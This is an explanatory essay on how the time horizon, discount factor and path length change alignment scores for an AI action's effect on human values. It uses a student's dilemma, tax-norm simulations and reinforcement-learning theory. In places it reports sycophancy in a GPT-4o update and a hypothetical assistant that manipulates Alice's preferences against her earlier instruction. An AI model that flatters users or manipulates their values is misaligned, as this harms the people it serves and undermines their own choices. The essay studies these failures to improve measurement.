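# Choosing the time horizon when scoring an action's effect on human values

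## What the score counts and where time enters

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in accordance with human values. An alignment metric is a rule for scoring numerically how well a system's behaviour fits those values. The behaviour scored may be one chatbot reply, one action in the world, or a standing rule that the system follows. These scores let a developer or an outside auditor compare two systems, or two versions of the same system, without relying on impressions.

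An action's effects continue after it ends, so every metric needs a horizon, the stretch of future time over which it counts those effects. The choice of horizon matters because an action that does good today often doesn't do good next month. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use the term "alignment myopia" for fitting AI to what users like in the moment while neglecting what follows. One case they cite is a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI made the specialists more productive at first but they gradually lost expertise. Denton and colleagues review other people's research, and they do not hold training methods solely responsible for such losses. Their survey is good evidence that early and late effects can be opposite, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

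METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses "time horizon" differently in its set of measurements *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. There it means the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing.

### A student's dilemma

Suppose a student cannot decide whether to report a friend for cheating in an exam and asks an AI assistant. The assistant gives a verdict instead of drawing out the student's own reasons, and the student acts on it. The student is relieved, and over the first week their situation comes to fit their values better, by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit then worsens by 0.1 in each of the next five weeks, because the student cannot explain the decision to the friend and feels that it was really someone else's. The student may also come to care less about forming independent views after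 learning that the assistant will give verdicts on request, but these figures don't include that effect.

The figures are hypothetical, but people do hand over decisions of this sort. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They found users who asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them almost unaltered. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came to regret it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers could seldom tell from a chat log what the user did next, so they mostly rated the potential for harm, and their data contain nothing like six weekly readings for one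 person.

### States, paths and rewards

To score the student's six weeks, we divide them into six transitions, one per week. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and a state is a description of the world at one time. Together the transitions form a path, a sequence in which each transition starts where the one before it ended. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car with three possible states: safe, unsafe, and in an accident. Driving fast can take the car from safe to unsafe and then to an accident. For someone who values safety, the move into the unsafe state is a loss of 0.2 and the accident is a further loss of 0.4.

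The −1 to 1 scale comes from *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), whose metric Barez and Torr build on. The number measures how much a person prefers one state to another with respect to a given value, such as equality between men and women. For that value, a move from unequal to equal pay would get a positive number, a move back would get a negative one, and a change in engineers' salaries as such should make no difference. The metric then averages these numbers over the transitions of many possible paths. It scores norms, meaning rules that govern behaviour, rather than single acts. A 20% income tax is a norm because it changes the state a person ends up in on receiving a salary. "Settle a student's dilemma when asked" could be another. Applying the scale to one action on one occasion, as in the student's case, is a simplification.

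Reward is a closely related idea from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. The system receives a number, the reward, at each step, and its goal is to maximize the long-run total. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard model, a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. They warn that the reward must express what the designer wants achieved. If a chess program earns reward for taking pieces, it may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

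Some things people care about do not show up in any one transition. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, give the example of wanting dessert after the main course. Whether a dinner meets that wish depends on the order of events, and they point out that a designer can attach the reward to the whole path for this reason. A student who wants to think a question through before hearing anyone's verdict has the same type of preference, which weekly figures could miss.

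The length of a step also has to be chosen. Sutton and Barto note that steps can be successive stages of decision rather than equal intervals of clock time, and that the decisions can range from setting the voltage in a robot's motor to choosing whether to go to graduate school. Six steps are six weeks for the student, but they could be six messages in one evening's conversation. A horizon of "six steps" therefore doesn't specify an amount of calendar time until someone fixes the length of a step.

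### Scoring an action and training on the score

A metric can be wrong without doing much damage. Suppose an evaluator counts only the effects in the first week and records +0.3 for the assistant's verdict. The record is misleading, but anyone who looks at the following month can correct it, and in the meantime the error doesn't change how the assistant behaves.

A training objective is the quantity that training is set up to increase, so the same mistake in an objective changes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer gives a language model a prompt, rates its responses using reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the ratings reflect only the first week, training makes the assistant more likely to settle dilemmas for any student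 who asks.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Among several changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to produce the effect. The checks before release also failed to stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but that trial also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A test with the same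 time horizon as the training objective is unlikely to reveal what the objective leaves out.

Claude's users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation. They suggest that momentary approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. Scoring over a longer horizon would reverse the favorable rating in the first case, but might not in the second.

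A useful metric can also be a bad target for optimization. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future. In one of its six parts, which closely resembles the student's case, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. A second language model grades the reply, starting from ten points and deducting for listed faults. Across 25 models the average score on this part was 39.2%, and the typical reply hesitated but then recommended a course of action anyway. Sturgeon and colleagues write that the scores "should not be optimization targets" for developers. One possible reason is that a model trained to avoid the deductions might learn to withhold advice from everyone, including people who need it.

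HumanAgencyBench also shows that a metric can have a time horizon without measuring anything over time. The grader reads one reply, and nobody follows the user afterwards. The horizon comes from the list of faults, which reflects how the designers expect such replies to affect people. Sturgeon and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and effects across sessions to later research.

### Values served and values held

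*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional alignment work as specifying human goals for the AI to learn and evaluating whether the AI meets them. This work usually treats the goals as stable and independent of the AI. Kirk and colleagues object that preferences are neither, and that a long relationship with an AI system can shape them. If they are right, the phrase "effect on human values" is ambiguous.

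An effect on human values can be a change in values served, which is how well the state of the world satisfies a person's or group's values, or a change in values held, which is what those values are. The +0.3 and the −0.1s in the student's case are changes in values served, while caring less about forming independent views is a change in values held. The two can conflict. A student who no longer minds borrowing opinions may be more satisfied, because borrowing them no longer frustrates one of the student's values, even though nothing in the student's circumstances has improved.

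Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with a story about Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content. The assistant has served her well if we judge it by the values she holds at the end, but it has manipulated her according to those she started with.

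Sharma and colleagues draw a related distinction between whether a person's value judgments are authentic, meaning true to the person's own values, and whether the world matches those values. Someone who values deep friendship may see their situation clearly and judge it by that standard, but live too far from any friends. That person's values are poorly served, but nobody has tampered with them. Authenticity also differs from the values held. If a student adopts the assistant's verdict while still wishing to think independently, the judgment is inauthentic but the student's values are intact. The values held change only if that wish fades.

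Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, since good teachers often cause it, but a metric may have no way to record it. In the metric of Sierra and colleagues, a preference depends on the person, the value and the two states, but not on the date, so the sixth week is scored with the same preferences as the first. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their formalism can't track values as they change.

### Four choices inside the horizon

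"A horizon of six weeks" leaves open, or implicitly settles, four choices: when to stop counting, how much weight to give each date, what to compare the action with, and whose values to judge by at each date. Changing any one of them can turn the student's result from bad to good.

The stopping date is the obvious place where time enters the score. If we simply add up the student's weekly figures, the total is +0.3 after one week, zero after four and −0.2 after six. Stopping at six weeks is no more neutral than stopping at one, because the decline might continue or reverse in the seventh.

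Weights can change the sign of the total even when the stopping date stays the same. If the last five weeks count at half weight, the six-week total goes from −0.2 to +0.05. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts later rewards, meaning it gives them less weight. Sierra and colleagues weight all transitions equally but suggest that one might want to give the distant future more weight because it may matter more. Some dates can also have zero weight. Klassen and colleagues imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes, and they check the results only after every tenth restaurant, because after any one dinner somebody would nearly always be disappointed.

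The score also depends on what one compares the action's effects with, which is easier to overlook. The student's figures compare the end of each week with its beginning, so they attribute everything that happened in between to the assistant. Comparing with a baseline, an alternative course of events, gives a different answer. Suppose that without a reply the student would have kept agonising and lost 0.1 in each of the six weeks. Against that baseline, the verdict did 0.4 of good in the first week and no harm later. Now suppose the alternative was an assistant that asked questions until the student reached a view, with no change in the first week and a gain of 0.1 in each of the next five. Against that baseline, the verdict did 0.7 of harm in total. Carroll and colleagues define an AI system's influence on people's preferences by comparison with a system that does nothing, but doing nothing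 is seldom the realistic alternative for an assistant that somebody has already asked for help. Any baseline has to extend as far into the future as the horizon does, and nobody can observe it.

The score also depends on whose standards we use. The −0.1 in the fifth week is a loss by the standards of the student who first asked the question. If the student has stopped caring about independent views by the fourth week, and the losses came only from that concern, the student will report no loss in the fourth, fifth and sixth weeks. If we score each week by the student's standards at the time, the six-week total rises by 0.3 to +0.1, entirely because the student has stopped caring.

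## How path length changes a value-alignment score

Sierra and colleagues' metric sets the stopping date by the path length l, the number of transitions in each path. Anything after transition l gets no weight. How much the choice of l matters depends on whether the metric records how much the world improved or worsened during each step, or how good the world is when the step ends.

### The formula

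Let Prf(s, s′) be a person's preference, on the scale from −1 to 1, for state s′ over state s. Ideally one would add up the preferences over every transition of every path possible under the norm being scored, and divide by the number of transitions. That is rarely practical, so Sierra and colleagues draw x paths at random, all of length l, and calculate:

alignment = (sum of Prf(state before, state after) over all l transitions of all x paths) ÷ (x × l)

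Raising l changes the quantity being estimated, while raising x only makes the estimate more precise. Sierra and colleagues limit l to keep the calculation manageable, especially when the number of possible states is infinite. They do not argue that later effects are unimportant.

Barez and Torr average the preferences within each path, then average the results over paths. This gives the same score as pooling all transitions if the paths are equally long, but otherwise the scores can differ a lot. Suppose a driving norm leads to two possible paths. One ends in a crash after two transitions, with preferences of −0.2 and −0.4. The other has ten transitions of safe driving, each with a preference of 0. Pooling all twelve transitions gives −0.6/12, or −0.05. Averaging path by path gives −0.15, because the crash path gets half the weight instead of a sixth. Pooling gives short paths little weight,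 which is a drawback if disasters cut paths short.

Both versions weight early and late transitions equally. Sierra and colleagues call this an initial proposal and suggest giving the distant future more weight. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) instead mention discounting the distant future, but leave that for future work. Carles Sierra co-wrote both papers, so they are better read as leaving the question open than as disagreeing. Barez and Torr don't discuss the question.

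### The student's score at six cut-offs

The student's six weeks form a single path, so x is 1 and only l varies. In the table, the "level" is how well the student's values are served at the end of each week, relative to where the student started.

| Cut-off l (weeks) | Change in the last week | Total change | Average change | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
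| 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

The formula's score is the average change. It supports the assistant's verdict up to the third week, is neutral at the fourth and is negative from the fifth. It always has the same sign as the total change, but dividing by l makes it smaller. If the student stays at −0.2 for the rest of the year, the average change after 52 weeks is −0.004, which looks like no effect, although the student is as badly off as in week six. The score's size also depends on the length of each time step. Counting the same six weeks as 42 daily steps gives an average of −0.005 instead of −0.03.

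The average level is still positive at six weeks, because the student spent three weeks above the starting point and only two below it. If the student then stays at −0.2, the average level turns negative in the eighth week and reaches −0.17 after a year. So at six weeks, the average change counts against the assistant even though the average level is in its favour. After a year, the average level is clearly against the assistant and the average change is almost neutral.

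### Changes and levels

The contrast is greater when a harm is permanent. Barez and Torr's driving example, with preferences of −0.2 and then −0.4, ends at the accident. Suppose the harm from the accident is permanent, so nothing gets better or worse afterwards and every later transition has a preference of zero. If the safe state has a level of zero, the level is −0.2 after the first step and −0.6 from the second step on.

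| Path length l | Average change | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 100 | −0.006 | −0.596 |

The average change shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, while the average level approaches −0.6. An auditor who rejects any norm with an average change below −0.05 would reject fast driving at l = 10 and accept it at l = 100, even though the crash is the same. Comparing two norms at the same l is safer. Always driving slowly scores zero at every length, so it still narrowly beats fast driving at l = 100. Barez and Torr report an average of about −0.22 for fast driving over four possible paths. They don't list the paths, so a reader can't tell how much of that figure is due to path length.

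Averaging changes also ignores how long a harm lasts. The average change is −0.006 whether the car crashes in the first two of 100 steps or the last two, but the average level is −0.596 for the early crash and −0.008 for the late one. If the car crashes at the start and someone undoes all the harm at step 50, the changes add up to zero, as if there had never been a crash, but the average level is −0.29.

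There is still a good reason to score changes. A level depends on the starting state, so a norm introduced in a very unequal society may get a poor average level however much it helps. Measuring levels from the starting state, as in both tables, removes that problem without making the harm fade, but it does not replace a baseline.

The choice of path length makes a large difference even in the research that produced the formula. Both Sierra and colleagues and Montes and Sierra test the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The state of the world is the pair of the players' running totals.

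Sierra and colleagues' main preference for equality measures how much inequality falls during a round, where inequality is the gap between the two players' totals divided by the larger total. Montes and Sierra instead score how equal the totals are after the round, whatever they were before it. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other always defects. Inequality jumps to its maximum in the first round and stays there. If we count the start, when neither player has anything, as perfect equality, the first formula gives −1 for the first round and zero for every later one, which averages −0.1 over ten rounds. The second formula gives −1 in every round, so its average is −1. The two scores differ by a factor of ten for the same game, value and path length.

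Montes and Sierra explain that monitoring the disparity that eventually arises was more useful than comparing consecutive states because their game begins from perfect equality. They don't mention that this choice also stops the score from shrinking as paths get longer.

### When only the first and last states count

The fading has a simple algebraic cause. Let u(s) be how well state s satisfies the value, and suppose that the preference between two states is just the difference, Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s). The total over three transitions is then

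(u(s₁) − u(s₀)) + (u(s₂) − u(s₁)) + (u(s₃) − u(s₂)) = u(s₃) − u(s₀).

The intermediate states cancel however long the path is, so the total is the difference between the first and last states, and the average is that difference divided by the path length, l. A student who was miserable for four weeks and recovered in the last week would get the same score as a student who was unaffected throughout.

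Path length also limits how large the score can be. A preference between any two states, including the first and the last, must lie between −1 and 1, so the total can't exceed 1 in size and the average can't exceed 1/l. At l = 10, every norm must score between −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale that nominally runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.1 can therefore look like weak alignment even though it is the highest possible at that length.

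Changing the path length l can change which of two norms scores higher because it changes which state comes last, although dividing by l has no such effect at a given length. In one of Sierra and colleagues' tests, one player always cooperates, the other chooses at random, and there are three tax rules: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. With ten rounds, the incremental tax came out best for equality. Given their payoffs, all three rules would tie after one round, because the players are then either equal or one of them has nothing, and taxing the winner's gain doesn't change that. The incremental tax leads only from the second round, and its lead over no tax is about 0.007 at l = 2, 0.003 at l = 10 and 0.0003 at l = 100.

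Preferences can also be ratios rather than differences. Another of Sierra and colleagues' formulas, for a player who cares only about personal gain, divides each round's winnings by the player's new total. A player who wins 6 in every round then gets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The average is 1 after one round, 0.29 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred, although the player's income never changes. This decline comes from the choice of preference as well as from the division by l.

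Barez and Torr note that preferences might not be additive. For instance, someone might rate a direct move from safe to accident at −0.5, but give the two stages of the same move ratings that add up to −0.6. Even the total would then depend on how many steps the modeller divides the crash into.

### Where the path lengths come from

Much can depend on l, so one would expect papers to justify its value. Sierra and colleagues use 20,000 paths of ten transitions and give no reason for ten. Montes and Sierra use 10,000 paths, also of ten transitions, and describe ten only as "the number of game iterations", which doesn't explain the choice. Neither group tries another length. This is forgivable for a toy game that illustrates a definition, but the results show only how norms compare after ten rounds.

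The next papers change the score but still use paths of ten transitions. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, score only the final state of each path. They simulate a society of 200 agents who pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then shared out. Ten of the agents try to evade the tax. A search algorithm looks for the tax rules that leave wealth most equal after ten transitions, and the best rules it finds score 0.95 out of 1. A score for the final state doesn't shrink as paths get longer, so a permanent harm keeps its full weight. But the path length l now determines when the state is scored, and in the student's case that timing decides whether the score is positive or negative.

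Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, argue for scoring only the final state because a norm's worth lies in the outcomes it brings about, so the score should consider its "ultimate consequences". This is a respectable position, but it doesn't support stopping after ten rounds. The tenth state is last only because the simulation ends there, and a tax system that lost all its benefits in the eleventh round would score just as well. They propose a fixed path length for "computational convenience" and list ten among the search settings without further comment. They also mention scoring every state along the path and taking the average or the minimum, which is less sensitive to the final state.

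The 2022 article also measures improvement in a way that doesn't fade as the path gets longer. It compares each set of norms with a baseline in which the society never changes, so the baseline's score is the score of the starting state. For equality, this is 0.34, and the best norms gain 0.61 over it. This gain is the total change from the first state to the last, without dividing by l.

Later work by another group, *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to dealing with length. It averages the levels of all states along a path with no planned end, "thus making path length irrelevant". Length does become irrelevant in the long run if the average settles, but it still matters over a finite stretch. The student's average level, for example, goes from +0.30 to +0.05 in six weeks.

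Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not set out to test path length, but their experiment is still the clearest evidence in these papers that it can change which option ranks first. A truck delivers water to four villages, and the score is how equally water is distributed per person. A short-sighted policy always picks the delivery that makes the distribution most equal immediately afterwards, so nothing can beat it at l = 1. Over a long run, it averaged 0.71, against about 0.84 for a policy trained on the long-run average. The short-sighted policy never visited the smallest village, which has 25 inhabitants, because a delivery there would at first give them far more water per head than anyone else. It couldn't take into account that the village would use up the surplus within a few steps. These averages come from one starting state, but the trained policies also did better in the medium and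 long term when averaged over 1,000 random starts.

They also warn that a good average can hide intolerable moments, such as a time when a village lacks water for basic needs, so they trained another policy with a penalty for any state scoring below 0.7. In the same test, it stayed above 0.7 and averaged 0.81, about 0.03 lower than without the penalty. Lengthening the path can't provide this protection, because one terrible day affects the average less on a longer path.

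Some of the group's later work learns people's values from their choices, which can leave the time horizon implicit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as a ranking of whole items, such as train trips, with no path length and no weights for early and late effects. Anyone comparing two trips has to decide, perhaps without noticing, how much a bad last hour counts against a pleasant first one.

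*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring step by step, but adds up the scores without dividing by path length. For the paper's route-choice example, a sum is clearly better than an average. Suppose one route has two road segments that each use 1 unit of fuel, and another has five that each use 0.8. The second route has the better average but uses twice as much fuel in total. But with a plain sum, a state that stays bad adds to the loss at every step, so the total depends heavily on when the counting stops.

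The same article is the only one of these that gives a reason for its number. In its other example, simulated firefighters work in a burning high-rise with no fixed end to the task, and "some initial experiments" suggested that 50 actions were a "sufficiently large" horizon. This is at least the right kind of reason, because trying several lengths ties the number to the problem. The route-choice example needs no such number because a trip ends at its destination, but the effects of advice to a student have no comparable end point.

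## Cut-offs, discount factors and terminal values

A fixed path length is a hard cut-off that gives every step within it full weight and later steps none. Under geometric discounting, the weight instead falls gradually and never reaches zero. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight by γ for each step of delay, so the student's first week has weight 1, the second γ, the third γ² and so on.

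### The effective horizon

The effective horizon of such a score is the sum of its weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). An effect of the same size every week, for ever, gets the same total as if we counted the first 1/(1−γ) weeks in full and ignored the rest. At γ = 0.9, that is ten weeks.

A lot of weight lies beyond the effective horizon. The steps after the first T carry a share γ^T of the total weight. At γ = 0.9, 35% of the weight falls after the first ten weeks, and it takes 29 weeks to cover 95%.

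If nothing changes after the sixth week, the student's discounted total is 0.3 − 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵).

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (weeks) | Weight in the first six weeks | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% | +0.20 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 82% | +0.07 |
| 0.83 | 5.9 | 67% | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 47% | −0.07 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6% | −0.19 |

The sign changes near γ = 0.83, so a designer can switch between approving and condemning the assistant's verdict by changing γ slightly. If we instead assumed that the student kept losing 0.1 a week forever, the sign would change at γ = 0.75.

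A cut-off after T steps leaves out at most γ^T × r/(1−γ), where r is the largest possible reward in one step (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). Suppose no week can help or hurt the student by more than 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the weeks after the sixth could then shift the total by up to 0.53 either way, far more than the −0.07 on which the verdict is based. To keep the possible error below 0.05, an evaluator would have to follow the student for 29 weeks.

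γ sets the effective horizon in steps, so it has to change with the length of a step. A γ of 0.9 per week is equivalent to about 0.985 per day. Switching to daily steps and leaving γ at 0.9 would cut the effective horizon from ten weeks to ten days.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" differently, to mean roughly how many steps a system must search ahead to find the best next action if it estimates the value of everything later by random play. That number depends on the task, whereas 1/(1−γ) depends only on the discount factor.

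Discounting removes the conflict between scoring changes and scoring levels, provided the path has no end. A change in one week shifts the level in that week and every later week, and the weights of those weeks add up to 1/(1−γ) times the weight of the week of the change. The discounted total of the changes therefore equals the weighted average of the levels. If the student stays at −0.2 for ever, both come to −0.07 at γ = 0.9. The permanent car crash scores −0.56 whether the path has two transitions or a hundred, so the harm no longer fades as the path gets longer.

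### What a discount factor can stand for

A developer might set the discount factor γ to 0.9 for several reasons, which call for different values of γ. Often the reason is mathematical convenience. Without discounting, endless benefits of 0.1 and 0.2 a week both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be used to rank them. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 1 and 2. But any γ below 1 would make the totals finite, so convenience doesn't justify choosing 0.9 in particular.

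A lower discount factor, γ, also makes learning faster and estimates less noisy. A designer may also lower γ because they distrust a model's long-range predictions. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor "artificial" when it is part of the solution method rather than the problem, and they warn that results can depend heavily on it. In their test, high values slowed learning and low values produced worse policies (rules for what to do in each state).

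A discount factor γ can also represent a constant chance, 1−γ, that the process ends at each step. The expected undiscounted total then equals the discounted total. A γ of 0.9 would mean a 10% chance each week that the student's decision stops having effects, perhaps because the friend moves away. This interpretation is the easiest to check because it makes a factual claim. It is also easy to get wrong, because the chance of ending may depend on the state or the action. For example, reckless driving makes a trip more likely to end in a crash, and a fixed γ doesn't account for that.

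Finally, γ can express a preference for earlier effects. Whether anyone ought to have that preference is a moral question, but a fixed γ may also be unable to describe the preferences people have. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody had shown that it can, and gives an example in which it can't. A walker must follow a cliff for ever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis values the low path at 100, the middle one at 0 and the high one at 50, and also assigns values to four routes that include jumps. None of these values looks irrational, yet no model with three states and a fixed γ can reproduce them all. With γ = 0.9 and rewards fitted to the high path and the four routes with jumps, the low path comes out at −30 and the middle one at −20, so the low path wrongly ranks below the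 middle one.

Pitis starts from a set of conditions for rational planning and derives a discount factor that varies with the state and the action. The factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as future rewards are still discounted over the long run. This fits more preferences than a fixed factor, but the designer has to justify many numbers instead of one.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

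One way to avoid choosing γ is to score the average reward per step over an endless future, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did with their water deliveries. Discounting can favour an option with a lower average reward. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent can endlessly repeat either a printer loop, which yields an average of 1 per step, or a mail loop, which yields 2. The mail loop's reward comes later, so an agent with γ below about 0.80 chooses the printer loop.

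The drawback is that a long-run average ignores everything gained or lost in any finite period, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains. If the student is miserable for ten years and then recovers completely, the average is zero, the same as if the assistant had done no harm.

Blackwell optimality can distinguish between policies that have the same average reward. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best one for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. Every such policy also has the best possible average reward, but the reverse doesn't hold. Dewanto and Gallagher describe two policies that each collect 2 in total and then nothing for ever. Both have an average reward of zero, but only the one that collects its reward sooner is Blackwell-optimal.

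In the student's case, suppose the choice is between the verdict, which leaves the student at −0.2 permanently, and a reply that changes nothing. The verdict scores lower at every γ above about 0.83, so it is not Blackwell optimal, and nobody has to choose between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ above which any policy that is best under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. They also showed how to calculate an upper limit on this threshold from the rewards and the chances of moving between states. The threshold differs from problem to problem, so no value of γ is high enough for all of them.

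Blackwell optimality gives no weight to how long people must wait. Suppose a policy makes everyone worse off by 1 for ten years and better off by 0.001 for ever after. For γ close enough to 1, the permanent gain outweighs the ten bad years, so the policy beats doing nothing. Average reward gives the same answer. Both criteria remove the need to pick a discount factor by treating any finite wait as acceptable for a permanent gain, and both require a forecast over an infinite future.

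### Weights that reverse a plan

With geometric weights, unlike other declining weights, a plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow if nothing unexpected happens. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) distinguished between weights that depend on the date itself and weights that depend on how near it is. A person may give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday or because the date is near, and only the second weight changes as the date approaches. Strotz showed that when weights depend on nearness, a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will in general stick to it only if the weights have the form k^t, which is geometric discounting. With those weights, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

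Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. With weights of 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t is the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $91.67, less than $100 today, but $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28, more than the $14.29 for $100 in 30 days. Geometric weights can't reverse the choice, because each extra day multiplies the value by the same γ.

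A hard cut-off can cause the same trouble if it moves forward as time passes. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) imagine an agent that can collect a prize once. The prize is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. An agent that always counts only the current step and the next plans to wait once and then collect 2/3. At the next step it faces the same kind of choice and waits again, so it never collects the prize. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes 3/4. A fixed end date also prevents endless waiting, because each calendar date keeps the same weight, but someone has to know the right date in advance.

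"The next six weeks" and "until the end of term" are therefore different kinds of horizon even when they cover the same days. The difference doesn't matter for a score that an evaluator calculates once, but an assistant that plans afresh every week with a six-week horizon could keep postponing an awkward but useful conversation with the student. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom seem to have serious problems as a result, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that nearly consistent weights cause only small losses. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) shows that plans can reverse even with geometric weights if γ itself changes over time.

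According to Strotz, people who foresee that they will change their minds can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Alice was trying to bind herself when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that scores each request only by its effects from that moment on has no reason to follow such an instruction.

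### People with different discount factors

A group may not discount geometrically even if each of its members does. If two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 count equally, their average weight falls from 1 to 0.7 after one step and to 0.53 after two. The group's discount factor is therefore 0.7 for the first step and 0.76 for the second, and it climbs towards 0.9 as the impatient person's weights become negligible compared with the other's. Economists know of this problem, and *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) mentions it as one source of time inconsistency.

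The same thing can happen to a single person with several aims. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day's play is worth 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3 with γ = 0.9. If we add the two values, playing for ever is worth 1.00, working for ever 3.00, playing once and then working 3.20, and playing twice and then working 3.18. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the figures will be the same tomorrow, so the person will play again, and will end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

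Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that the group's preferences obey the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, that its plans don't reverse, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the group's value must then be a weighted sum of the members' values, say with weights w₁ and w₂. Today, the group weights the members' values from tomorrow on by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. If its reward depended only on the current state and action, it would weight those same values by w₁ and w₂ when tomorrow came. The proportions match only if γ₁ = γ₂, so in general a group whose members discount differently can't have such a reward.

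The remedy is to multiply each member's weight by that member's own γ at every step, which makes the reward depend on history. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 2.70, while playing for another day and then working is worth 2.68, so the person works as planned. This requires only one extra number per member.

The drawback is that impatient members lose their influence. After ten days the weight of play relative to work is about 0.003. People's later preferences also have no effect, because the weights only carry out the first day's plan. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the influence of past plans gradually fades. In one example, the person's taste shifts over ten days towards occasional play. With slow fading, the best course is to play once, work for 23 days and then play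 every tenth day, which still gives the first day's planner 3.16 out of a possible 3.20.

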